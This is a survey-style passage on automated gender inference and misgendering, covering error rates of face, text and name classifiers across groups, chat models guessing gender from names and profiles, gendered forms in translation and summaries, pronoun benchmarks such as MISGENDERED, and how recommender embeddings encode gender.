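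Facial expression can also affect error rates. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three classifiers on AI-generated faces. On faces from an older image generator, one of them, InsightFace, correctly classified 84.8% of "happy" women but only 28.5% of "unhappy" ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched the gender the researchers had requested from the generator. The generator may have drawn unhappy women with more masculine faces, so some of the errors may come from the generator rather than the classifier. On neutral faces from a newer generator, another classifier was correct for 99.8% of women and 100% of men.

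### From faces to text

As with face classifiers, a text classifier's average accuracy can hide errors on a small group. Measuring errors for combinations of traits also matters, since a classifier that is accurate for women and for older people may still be inaccurate for older women.

In both fields, the labels contain assumptions about gender, and models now produce some of those labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used three models to classify the perceived gender of people in 3 million image regions, then used the results to train another classifier. The models could label a person "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear", but there was no non-binary label. All three agreed on about 73% of the regions, though even perfect agreement would have shown only that they classified appearances the same way.

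Skin tone and lighting have no direct counterpart in writing. Default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, so a photo can lose detail before it reaches a classifier. Other causes of the face errors could have a parallel in text, though. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might accompany face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data. Scheuerman and colleagues cite later research suggesting that classifiers rely on lips, eyes and cheeks rather than skin type. A text classifier could similarly do worse on people whose way of writing was rare in its training data.

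Faces also tend to offer more evidence of gender than text does. A clear portrait nearly always contains cues a program can use, which is why accuracy for cisgender people is often above 95%. By contrast, GPT-4o gave no gender for most of the student essays.

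## Error rates across groups in text and name classifiers

In 2023, Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee published *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data*, an audit of text classifiers similar to *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested three tools, then publicly available online, that guessed a writer's gender. uClassify was trained on 11,000 blogs, half of them by women. Readable, whose customers included Netflix and NASA, could also return "neutral". HackerFactor's Gender Guesser added up fixed weights for certain words and used no machine learning.

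The researchers collected 660,000 Reddit comments and 2.05 million Tumblr posts by men, women and non-binary people. The tools judged each comment or post separately. This is how often they correctly identified the writer's gender when the writer was a man or a woman.

| Tool | Reddit, men | Reddit, women | Reddit, average | Tumblr, men | Tumblr, women | Tumblr, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
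| uClassify | 13.4% | 95.1% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 88.8% | 52.2% |
| Readable | 41.0% | 54.7% | 47.8% | 36.9% | 46.2% | 41.6% |
| HackerFactor | 55.2% | 58.5% | 56.8% | 42.8% | 54.4% | 48.6% |

On average, the tools did about as well as random guessing, although Readable and HackerFactor both advertised 70% accuracy. A single comment offers little evidence, so it would be unfair to expect the 82% accuracy that the best PAN program reached with 100 tweets per person.

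uClassify's average hides the largest difference between men and women. It labeled nearly everything "female", which made it right about almost all the women's comments and wrong about almost all the men's. Readable's average makes it look slightly worse than it was. The other scores in the paper imply that Readable gave a gender to about 85% of the men's and women's Reddit comments and was right about 57% of those. The rest were apparently "neutral" answers, which counted as errors.

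None of the tools had a non-binary label. uClassify labeled more than 91% of the non-binary writers' texts "female", and "female" was also Readable's most common answer, at over 47%. HackerFactor leaned slightly toward "male" on Reddit (about 51%) and "female" on Tumblr (about 54%). Jaiswal and colleagues think these results reinforce a stereotype of non-binary people as effeminate. But uClassify also labeled about 87% of the men's Reddit comments "female", so its answers are weak evidence about non-binary writers in particular.

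### A third label

As a remedy, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a transformer model, to classify authors as "male", "female" or "non-binary". They preferred the version trained first on the Tumblr posts and then on 5,000 Reddit comments per gender. When tested on other Reddit comments, it correctly classified 90% of those by non-binary authors and 72% of those by men and women.

The 90% figure may partly reflect the forums' topics, because most of the Reddit labels came from the forum and only a little over 20% came from the commenters themselves.

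The researchers picked forums whose name or description mentioned a gender, and people there tend to write about gender. One of the paper's sample comments discusses whether someone can use both "he/him" and "they/them", and a sample Tumblr post is about belonging to the queer community. BERT labeled both writers non-binary, while the three older tools labeled them female. BERT's labels may reflect the topic in both cases, and it might have done no better than the older tools if the same people had been writing about a topic unrelated to gender.

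Tests across the two sites support this suspicion. A version of BERT trained only on Reddit correctly classified 93% of non-binary authors' comments there. On Tumblr, where all the bloggers had stated their own gender, it correctly classified 33% of non-binary authors' posts, no better than picking one of three labels at random. The preferred version, trained on both sites, correctly classified only 40.6% of a sample of 500 such posts.

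By contrast, a version of the classifier trained only on Tumblr correctly labeled 75% of non-binary authors' Reddit comments but only 24% of women's, so it probably labeled many people non-binary who weren't. A better test would use comments that people of known gender had posted in forums unrelated to gender.

### Why 58% can beat 50% by a lot

Jaiswal and colleagues also gave ChatGPT 1,500 texts from each site, 500 per gender, and asked it to choose among the three labels. It was right 75.7% of the time on Reddit and 39.7% on Tumblr. Its average of about 58% is well above the 33% expected from random guessing with three labels, whereas the other tools chose between two labels and scored roughly the 50% expected from guessing.

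The comparison is fairer if every tool is tested on all three groups. The older tools then score zero for the non-binary authors, and their overall scores on the same texts fall well below 50%.

| Tool | Reddit | Tumblr | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75.7% | 39.7% | 57.7% |
| uClassify | 36.7% | 35.2% | 36.0% |
| HackerFactor | 37.5% | 33.9% | 35.7% |
| Readable | 30.8% | 26.4% | 28.6% |

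The paper's averages are confusing because they include the non-binary authors for some tools but not others. ChatGPT's lead is large on Reddit and small on Tumblr, which again fits the idea that the Reddit comments revealed their writers' gender. Today's models would probably score differently on both.

### Looking up a name

Name classifiers are usually simpler than text classifiers. They look up a first name in records that list gender, such as US birth records, and find what share of the people with that name are women. Some also use the person's country, since an Andrea is usually a woman in the United States and a man in Italy.

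Lockhart, King and Munsch give the example of the name Leslie in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*. If 77% of the Leslies on a typical tool's list are women, the tool labels every Leslie a woman and gets the other 23% wrong.

The 77% may not apply to the people a researcher is studying. The American Sociological Association's sex and gender section is 83% women, and its mathematical sociology section is 33%. If the list contains equal numbers of women and men, the odds calculation used earlier for heart emoticons gives a Leslie in the first section a 94% chance of being a woman and a Leslie in the second a 62% chance.

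Lockhart and colleagues surveyed 19,924 people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and compared their answers with the output of four gender inference tools. The most popular tool, genderize.io, had an overall error rate of 4.6%, but the rate varied widely across groups.

| Group | Share misgendered by genderize.io |
|---|---|
| Men | about 2% |
| Women | about 6.5% |
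| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 100% |

The first two figures are estimates, calculated from the overall rate and the finding that the tool misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. Non-binary people made up less than 1% of the sample but roughly a sixth of the errors.

The 57% error rate for transgender people mostly reflects errors on non-binary people, whom genderize.io could not have labeled correctly. They made up 92% of the transgender people it misgendered. Among transgender people who were not non-binary, the error rate was roughly one in ten, about twice the overall rate, but this is only a rough estimate because there were fewer than 50 of them. A name tool may easily classify someone who has changed their first name to match their gender, if its database has the new name.

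Chinese names lose information when people write them in Latin letters. Two Mandarin names, one masculine and one feminine, both become "Zhang Wei". Labeling every Zhang Wei a man misgenders every woman with that name, and a longer list of names can't fix this. The tool also had high error rates for Vietnamese and Korean scholars, and lower ones for Indian and Japanese scholars. Spanish names often keep clear signs of gender, and the tool misgendered Hispanic scholars much less often than Asian scholars.

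A classifier that makes more errors for one group than for others can spoil a study even if nobody minds the individual errors. A researcher using such a classifier to test whether journals discriminate against Chinese women could count nearly half of them as men.

### Chat models and Chinese names

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested whether chat models do better. They drew 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters from a dataset of about 30 million company shareholders, which shows how many women and men have each name. They chose half of the names to be ambiguous, meaning that fewer than 80% of the people with that name were of the same gender. They counted an answer as right if it matched the majority gender for the name.

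| Tool | Share of names labeled | Accuracy on those | Majority-female names labeled "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | 40.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | 10.4% |

The chat models look much more accurate partly because they answered "Unknown" for most names and labeled mainly the easier ones. Haiku and genderize.io were each right on 85.4% of the 735 names that both labeled. Gemini was more accurate than genderize.io on the names that both labeled, at 87.7% against 80.9%.

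Even a perfect lookup, which always gave a name's majority gender, would be wrong for one in five people with these names. A model that answers "Unknown" avoids many of those errors, but a researcher who then drops the unlabeled names will lose most of the Chinese women from the study. Haiku would label only one in ten majority-female names as female.

Sets of mostly Western names are far easier to classify. Pipal and colleagues also tested the tools on 300 authors cited in political science journals, and every tool was right about at least 97% of the authors it labeled. A research assistant assigned the reference labels from public profiles, so the labels record perceived gender.

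*Performance of name-to-gender inference* compared three commercial tools and found that a confidence threshold reduced wrong labels but left many more people unclassified, especially people from Asian countries. Thresholds have the same drawback in face classifiers.

People can also lose out when a tool doesn't assign a gender to their name. In *The Legibility Gap*, Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026) ran a popular name tool on 4.5 million scientists. It assigned a gender to about 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names, and to about 10% of Thai, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese ones. They also examined papers whose authors had used such a tool to check how many women they cited. These papers had a larger share of recognizably female names in their references than similar papers (30.8% against 23.8%), but a smaller share of names that the tool couldn't classify, some of which belong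 to women.

That comparison can't show that the check caused the difference, so Wang and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, 750 Americans picked scholars for a real Facebook advertisement. Some then learned what percentage of their picks were women before choosing one more. Learning this raised the share who chose a Western woman from 10.8% to 21.1%. The share who chose an Eastern woman rose from 8.2% to 10.8%, which could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, Chinese and South Korean participants showed much the same pattern, so unfamiliarity with the names probably wasn't the main reason for the difference.

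### Why researchers still use these tools

Researchers who know about these problems still use name tools, including some who measured the problems themselves. The oldest defense is that there is no alternative. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018) wrote in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* that asking people is clearly best but isn't feasible in large studies of historical publications. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* makes the same argument for a dataset of researchers, while acknowledging that names don't reveal gender identity. This argument is good when authors are dead or can't be reached, but poor for a website or chatbot, which can ask its users.

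A second defense is that the results concern groups rather than individuals. Wang and colleagues interpret their own name-based results this way. Errors can partly cancel out in a total, and a researcher can reduce them further by using probabilities instead of labels, so that 100 Leslies count as 77 women rather than 100. Lockhart and colleagues also recommend this. But it doesn't help if the errors go mostly in one direction, as they do for Chinese women, or if the list includes no non-binary people.

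Others argue that they want to measure perceived gender. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) asked whether programmers on Stack Overflow favor answers by men. Readers there see the author's username, not their gender identity, so a tool that guesses gender from the name and country may come close to what readers assume. Lockhart and colleagues also accept this use.

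The defense works only if the tool's guesses match readers' guesses. When Amendola and colleagues compared the tool with human raters, its F1 score was 92% for men's names but 68% for women's. They then reviewed 18 names on which the raters had disagreed with the tool about women, decided that the tool had been right about nine of them, and changed the raters' answers, which raised the score for women to 81%. If the aim is to measure perception, though, the tool should reproduce the raters' mistakes too, so the lower score is more relevant.

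Some researchers supplement names with better evidence where they can find it. In *Interact and React*, Brooke (2025) studied 433,187 people who had been active in the React software project on GitHub. Brooke started with names but also searched profiles for pronouns, gendered words and emojis, and a sign of non-binary identity overrode the guess from the name. This identified 975 non-binary people, whom a name tool alone would have misgendered or left out. It probably missed many others, since those 975 were 0.2% of the total, while 1% of React developers in a separate survey had described themselves as non-binary or gender non-conforming. About 45% of the people remained unlabeled.

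The order of steps in a gender inference procedure can affect who is misclassified. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the Computer Science coauthorship network* (2025) describes a procedure that used names first and had human coders look people up only if the name was unclear. Its thresholds were strict enough that the name step mislabeled none of the men or women in a survey of computer science faculty. But the procedure misclassified all 15 non-binary scholars in the survey, including three whom the coders recognized as non-binary, because the name step had already labeled those three as men or women.

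### Profiles on X

A chat model that can browse the web can use more than a name to infer gender. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave three models only the username of an account on X and told them to choose "Female" or "Male". The researchers had created 48 fake accounts and used GPT-4o to write tweets that fit each account's assigned gender, age, class and political leaning. X suspended 21 of the accounts, which left 27 for the main test.

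GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 did clearly better than chance. Llama-3-8B-Web, a small open model, barely beat chance and labeled none of the accounts female. A model with no preference would almost never go 27 accounts without choosing "female", so the lean toward "male" was probably real for these accounts. The researchers tested Llama only on fake accounts, so it is unknown whether the lean would appear with real people.

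All three models also inferred gender for the suspended accounts, where they had only a name and perhaps a picture, and were about as accurate. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the models relied mainly on names. If so, they are likely to share some of the problems of name-based tools, but none of the differences in this small experiment was statistically significant.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o and o3 on 1,384 real accounts whose owners had stated their gender in a survey. The models inferred gender more reliably than any other trait. GPT-4o was about equally accurate for women and men, while o3 was clearly more accurate for men. Neither test gave the models a non-binary option.

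### A million users

The larger a site is, the more people a given error rate affects. On a site with a million users, 2% of whom are non-binary, a binary classifier might correctly classify 84% of the women and men, which is roughly how well the best text classifiers do with plenty of writing from each person.

- Women and men labeled correctly: 980,000 × 0.84 = 823,200
- Women and men labeled wrongly: 980,000 × 0.16 = 156,800
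- Non-binary people labeled wrongly: 20,000
- Everyone labeled wrongly: 176,800

Overall accuracy is 82.3%. If the developer tested the classifier only on women and men, leaving out the 20,000 people it always misgenders, the reported figure would rise by less than two points, to 84%.

As the classifier gets better at labeling women and men, non-binary users make up a growing share of the errors.

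| Accuracy for women and men | Overall accuracy | People mislabeled | Share of them who are non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 82.3% | 176,800 | 11% |
| 95% | 93.1% | 69,000 | 29% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 29,800 | 67% |

If the platform had equal numbers of women and men, and the classifier mislabeled women 3.5 times as often as men, as genderize.io did, the same 156,800 errors would affect about 7% of the men and 25% of the women. Overall accuracy would still be 82.3%.

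Adding a non-binary label creates a different problem, because the group is small. Suppose 20,000 of a million users are non-binary, and a classifier recognizes 90% of them, as BERT did on Reddit, but also labels 10% of the women and men non-binary. It would correctly label 18,000 non-binary people and mislabel 98,000 women and men, so only about 16% of the people with that label would be non-binary. In the Reddit data, non-binary authors wrote 27% of the comments, so the same error rates would make about 77% of the non-binary labels correct.

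## Wrong gender in dialogue, translation and summaries

A chatbot can talk to someone in English for months without using a word that depends on their gender, since "I" and "you" are the same for everyone. In many other languages, it would struggle to avoid such words for even one exchange. Hebrew has one "you" for a man (*ata*) and another for a woman (*at*). In Hindi, the verb in "I do" is *karta* for a man and *karti* for a woman. A model can answer "unknown" when a researcher asks who wrote a neutral question, but it still has to choose an ending when it writes a gendered verb.

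Users often indicate their gender through the grammar of their messages. A woman who tells a chatbot in Hindi what she does will normally use the feminine verb form *karti*, and the chatbot can then use feminine forms for her. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users' factual errors, used masculine and feminine versions of its Hindi prompts because of this grammatical marking. The chatbots responded almost identically to both. Choosing the right gender is harder when a message is too short to contain a gendered form, or when the user writes in English and wants the result in another language.

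Neutral wording may not be available either. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) calls fully gender-neutral Polish largely unnatural and aims for text that explicitly marks all genders. That can work in a job advertisement, but a letter in one person's name needs the same gender in every first-person past-tense verb. *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* points out that inconsistency shows up sooner in Polish than in languages without such agreement. If a model writes *byłam* ("I was") and then *poszedłem* ("I went"), the letter's author changes from a woman to a man between sentences.

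Many languages use the masculine by convention when a person's gender is unknown. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) describes this convention in French, German and Dutch, where masculine forms can also stand for a mixed group. A masculine form in a chatbot's reply may therefore reflect grammar rather than a guess about the user, but it is still wrong for a woman who asks for a translation of her own biography.

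Most models seem to follow the convention. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) had people check a small sample of translations from English. Where the English left gender open, the models defaulted to masculine forms, except Cohere's Command R, which often chose feminine ones. Changing the default this way mostly means misgendering men instead of women. The automatic quality scores didn't reflect the difference in the models' gender choices.

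Stereotypes can also affect which gender a translation uses. *WMT24 Test Suite* (2024) used English dialogue in which a speaker of unstated gender describes themselves with an adjective. When the narration outside the quotation contained an adverb associated with women or men, the translated adjective tended to take the matching gender, for example in Czech. The adverb affected the gender at least as much as the adjective's meaning did.

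### One sentence, four translations

"I am glad to know you", said to a group of people, has four translations in Arabic, because the word for "glad" depends on the speaker's gender and the ending for "you" depends on the listeners' gender.

| Speaker | Listeners | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Men or a mixed group | *ana sa'id bi-ma'rifatikum* |
| Woman | Men or a mixed group | *ana sa'ida bi-ma'rifatikum* |
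| Man | Women | *ana sa'id bi-ma'rifatikunna* |
| Woman | Women | *ana sa'ida bi-ma'rifatikunna* |

The English sentence doesn't favor any of the four, so a translation program that returns only one has picked both genders for the user.

Written Arabic sometimes doesn't show the gender of the person addressed. Writers usually leave out short vowels, so "you played" is spelled the same whether it addresses a man (*la'ibta*) or a woman (*la'ibti*). A voice assistant reading the sentence aloud would have to pronounce one form or the other.

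### Rewriting to match the user's stated gender

Alhafni and colleagues built a system for Arabic that uses the grammatical gender the speaker and listener each want, instead of guessing the users' genders. Given a sentence, it changes only the words that conflict with those preferences.

The program works in three steps. A fine-tuned transformer first labels every word, marking *sa'ida*, for example, as a feminine word about the speaker. If the speaker has asked for masculine forms, the program then looks for the counterpart, *sa'id*. It tries a list drawn from its training data, then a rule-based tool for Arabic word forms, and finally a small neural network that spells out the new word letter by letter. If this produces several candidate sentences, a language model picks the most probable one.

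The researchers trained and tested the system on sentences from film and television subtitles. They labeled "my husband" as giving no information about the speaker's gender. On the test sentences, 88.86% of the system's changes were right (its precision, P), and it made 86.69% of the changes that were needed (its recall, R). Alhafni and colleagues combined the two in a score that gives precision more weight:

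F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R) = 88.42%

In a separate set of sentences used during development, 5.5% of the outputs contained an error. Nearly half of the sentences in the whole collection have no gendered words, so the error rate among those that do was probably closer to one in ten. Errors were more common when the listener was a woman (about 7% of outputs) than when the listener was a man (4%).

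The researchers then ran Google Translate's Arabic through the system. They measured the results with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. The scores are all low, but the differences between the rows are informative.

| Speaker and listener | Google Translate | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Man to man | 13.59 | 13.71 |
| Woman to man | 13.15 | 13.64 |
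| Man to woman | 11.38 | 13.30 |
| Woman to woman | 10.96 | 13.23 |

Rewriting cut the gap between the best and worst rows from 2.63 points to 0.48. Most of the original gap came from the listener's gender, so in these subtitles Google Translate's masculine default harmed the translation of "you" more than that of "I".

*The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (2022) turned the method into a web tool. The user types Arabic or English, sets a gender for "I" and "you", and gets Arabic with the gendered words highlighted. *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting* (2022) was a contest for other teams on the same problem. *GeNRe* (2025) rewrites text into gender-neutral French using collective nouns, which are words like "staff" that name a group without marking anyone's gender. Because they refer to groups, they are of little help in a sentence about one user.

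The Arabic system offers only masculine and feminine forms. Alhafni and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes non-binary users and say they knew of no published sociolinguistic research on alternatives for Arabic.

### The time it takes to fix a translation

Users without such a tool have to correct the gender by hand. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured how long this takes. They gave Google Translate's Italian, Spanish and German output to 74 translators and 14 high-school students, who lightly corrected it and made sure it referred to the people mentioned as women or as men. Each sentence was edited once for each gender, by different participants. This table shows the hours and minutes needed for 250 sentences.

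| Sentences | Feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear from the English | 2:58 | 2:11 |
| Italian, first person, gender unclear | 2:33 | 1:27 |
| Italian, biographies, gender unclear | 2:38 | 0:57 |
| Spanish, biographies, gender unclear | 2:13 | 1:13 |
| German, biographies, gender unclear | 2:12 | 0:30 |
| Italian, biographies, gender unclear (students) | 2:08 | 0:29 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 |

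The feminine versions took a little over twice as long on average and needed about three times as many edits. The difference is about 19 seconds per sentence, so a woman translating a ten-sentence biography of herself would spend roughly three minutes more than a man. In the first-person row, which is closest to a user writing about themselves, people had to edit 226 of the 250 sentences for a woman and 58 for a man.

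Even when the English contained a word like "she", the feminine versions took 36% longer. This was the smallest gap of the six, so Google Translate was evidently taking those words into account some of the time.

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the cost of the Italian corrections. Under a common pricing scheme, in which clients pay more for texts that need more editing, the feminine version of about 5,600 words would cost €202.63 and the masculine one €177.30. This estimate is fragile because the scheme charges a higher rate once the editing score passes 10, and the feminine texts scored 10.92. Slightly better translations would have made the prices equal. If the client pays by the word instead, the translator does the extra work unpaid.

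Every sentence in the study mentioned a person whose gender the translation had to mark, and an ordinary email would contain fewer such sentences. But the participants knew the target language and were told to look for gender. Someone who translates a cover letter into a language they can't read will spend no time on corrections and will send the employer the wrong gendered forms.

### People in the user's text

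The translation studies are directly relevant to users, even though they use translators and subtitle characters in place of users. Most misgendering benchmarks instead test how a model refers to a third person described in a text.

Someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email about a colleague will be the one who sends the result, including any misgendering. Kotek and colleagues designed *ProText* with such requests in mind. They had 100 English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States write its texts, which average 66 words. Each text is about one person, identified by a name, an occupation, a title such as "Mrs." or a family word such as "husband". The researchers varied whether that word suggests a man, a woman or neither, and whether the text uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun.

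In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each rewrote a set of texts, once as journalism and once as comedy. When the original contained "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time. When it contained "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gender, and the additions followed stereotypes, such as "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors. Gemini turned a social worker of unstated gender into a "nice lady". For words without a strong stereotype, such as "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she".

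Titles and family words led to more of these changes than names or occupations did. Some changes are easy to defend, such as using "he" for somebody's husband when the text gives no pronoun. Most readers would do the same, but the scoring rules count any new gendered pronoun as an error. GPT-4o's change to a text that calls Mrs. Thompson "they" throughout is harder to defend. It replaced "they" with "she", though it kept "they" inside a quotation.

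The rules allow models to replace "he" or "she" with "they", but the models did this selectively. Gemini used "they" for a male florist and a male hairdresser, but the researchers saw no model do this for someone who fit the stereotype for their job. Using neutral wording only for people who don't fit the stereotype is itself a kind of stereotyping.

In a blog post about the study, Kotek writes that models have become less likely to misgender people but are much more likely to assign a gender to someone who never had one in the text. *ProText* tested no older models, so it can't show whether misgendering has declined. Kotek also says that reviewers asked for more models and prompts, and expects that these would give the same results. That may be right about the models of early 2025, but only a new test could show whether it holds for current ones.

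The main *ProText* figures don't cover users. The researchers saw the models assign a gender to a text's author, as with the hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation, but they recorded such cases separately and give no rate for them alone. In another case, the writer was upset that Emma had broken up with them, and Gemini's news report referred to "his partner, Emma".

### Mistakes and assumptions in meeting summaries

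The people described in a meeting summary are often users too, since they may read it. In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o's summaries and divided the errors into two types. A gender mistake is assigning the wrong gender to someone whose gender the transcript indicates. A gender assumption is assigning any gender to someone whose gender the transcript leaves open, even if it happens to be correct.

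The researchers first wrote instructions for avoiding both errors in 42 languages and dialects. They started from existing style guides and consulted ten native speakers of each language. Germans disagreed about the asterisk in words like *Kolleg\*innen*, which is meant to include colleagues of every gender, so under the German instructions, the model should use it only if the user already has. Hebrew speakers objected to dots and dashes that serve a similar purpose.

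GPT-4o then generated transcripts of 20 imaginary meetings per language, and native speakers corrected them. GPT-4o summarized each transcript with and without the instructions. Three native speakers per language judged the summaries in 27 of the languages and dialects.

| | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% |
| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% |
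| Average quality (0 to 2) | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The 70% may overstate the problem in ordinary use, because some of the scenarios deliberately included a person whose gender the transcript left unclear.

With the instructions, assumptions fell in 96% of the languages but mistakes fell in only 54%, and the judges saw slightly more mistakes in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian. The instructions probably worked better against assumptions because a model can avoid those by choosing neutral words, while avoiding a mistake may require it to keep track of several people through a long conversation.

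Sitaram and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the summaries. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the human majority was 0.42 on assumptions and only 0.14 on mistakes. A company that relied on such a judge could easily miss that its product had become worse in Spanish.

The two research groups also treat neutral words differently. If a transcript makes clear that a participant uses "she" and the summary uses "they", *ProText*'s rules would accept the summary's wording, though Kotek and colleagues acknowledge that some people experience this as misgendering. Sitaram and colleagues include it in their definition of misgendering.

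### Tests with stated pronouns

A model could also misgender someone after being told which pronouns to use. Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023) tested this in *MISGENDERED* with fill-in-the-blank items. In one, the model is told that Aamari's pronouns are "xe/xem/xyr" and has to fill in the missing word in "Aamari was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion." "Xe" is one of several neopronouns, newer pronouns that some people use instead of "he", "she" or "they".

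The models had 11 sets of pronouns to choose from, so random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. On average, the models were right 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they", 14.1% for "xe" and 7.7% for neopronouns overall. They often went by a person's name instead of the stated pronouns, using "he" correctly for 92.1% of people with typically male names but only 34.7% of those with typically female ones. Neopronouns were also rare in the training data, where one large collection contained about 220 times as many masculine pronouns as forms of "xe".

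These models were small by later standards, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and their accuracy varied widely around the average. Meta's OPT got "they" right 21.2% of the time in a version with 350 million parameters and 94.2% in one with 6.7 billion.

*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) updated the test as *MISGENDERED+* and ran it on five models available in July 2025. The last two columns show accuracy when the prompt also contained a few solved examples.

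| Model | "he" | "they" | "xe" | "they", with examples | "xe", with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 99.1% | 100% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 94.2% | 71.5% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 55.7% | 79.4% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 46.5% | 99.7% | 92.6% |

DeepSeek-V3's low scores are weak evidence of how it handles newer pronouns, since it did even worse on "he". Giving it a few examples fixed most of the problem, so the low scores may have come from misinterpreting the task. The two best models did at least as well on "xe" as on "he", which would have been hard to predict from the 2023 results.

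*MISGENDERED+* adds a second task that reverses the first. The model reads a sentence such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and has to label Alex male, female or non-binary. Only "non-binary" counts as correct. Hossain and colleagues had warned against this inference, because people who use "xe" aren't necessarily non-binary, and people who use "he" or "she" may be. A high score therefore shows that a model follows the pronoun rather than the name, but the model could still be wrong about a real Alex's gender.

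### Why the tests disagree

Researchers commonly use two methods to test whether a model uses a person's stated pronouns. In the first, they insert each possible pronoun into a fixed sentence and check which version the model gives the highest probability. In the second, they let the model continue a text and check the first pronoun it uses. Subramonian and colleagues converted the three existing test sets so that they could apply both methods to each, using the pronouns "he", "she", "they" and "xe". Across six models, the two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of the items, and on 24.2% of those with "xe".

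Agreement on about 80% of items could occur by chance. If each method marks 90% of items correct and the verdicts are unrelated, the methods will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. On *MISGENDERED*, the correlation between the two verdicts was close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun, so a model's result on an item by one method barely helped predict its result by the other.

One reason is that the models probably would not write the fixed sentences themselves. On *TANGO*, another of the test sets, the researchers built the fixed sentences from the models' own continuations, and the correlations were moderate, between about 0.4 and 0.76. A model's continuations also vary from one attempt to the next, especially with "xe".

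Checking only the first pronoun also causes errors, because that pronoun may refer to another person in the story, or the model may start with the right pronoun and switch later. When two of the researchers read a sample of the continuations, they found that models often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or job. Llama-70B did this particularly often for people who use "xe". The automatic check doesn't count avoiding pronouns as misgendering, so a model can appear to handle a pronoun correctly without ever using it.

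Both methods also miss the unnecessary gendered nouns that models add. For example, some models generated text calling Elizabeth a girl even when the prompt gave Elizabeth's pronouns as "he/him/his".

Subramonian and colleagues recommend testing a model the way people will use it, so a dialogue system should be tested on dialogue. None of the three test sets covers how a chatbot addresses its own user. A model could get a perfect score for Aamari and still wrongly address its user as a man in Hebrew.

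## How an assumed gender changes answers and recommendations

A system can treat women and men differently without using gendered words. A film site may suggest different films to them, and a chatbot may answer the same request differently. Most users never see what anyone else received, so they are less likely to notice this than a wrong pronoun.

### How ratings reveal gender

Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of many users. On a film site, the data is a table with a row for each user, a column for each film, and ratings in some of the cells, and it doesn't include gender.

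A common method represents each user and each film as a list of numbers, or embedding. The predicted rating is

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

where u₁ to uₙ are the user's numbers and v₁ to vₙ are the film's. During training, a program adjusts all these numbers until the predictions come close to the known ratings. Nobody decides what each number stands for, but one of them might end up high for romances and low for war films. It would then also be high for users who like romances. Pinney, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Much Ado About Gender*, mention early work that illustrated the method with a scale running from films "geared toward females" to films for males.

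Suppose one number in an embedding is high for 60% of women and 30% of men. Guessing "woman" when it is high and "man" otherwise would be correct for 60% of the women and 70% of the men, or 65% of a group with equal numbers of each. A classifier can combine an embedding's many numbers just as it combines words.

The recommender has therefore encoded gender without having a record of it, which makes gender hard to delete. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LEGO* that even retraining the recommender from scratch wouldn't remove it, because gender was never in the training data.

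*BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) showed that a recommender could infer a user's gender from ratings alone. It needed only a fairly small number of other users who had stated their gender, so leaving the gender field blank gives a user little protection. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019) reported that a logistic regression model inferred gender from the original ratings with 80.2% accuracy. As with text, that figure is hard to interpret without the majority baseline.

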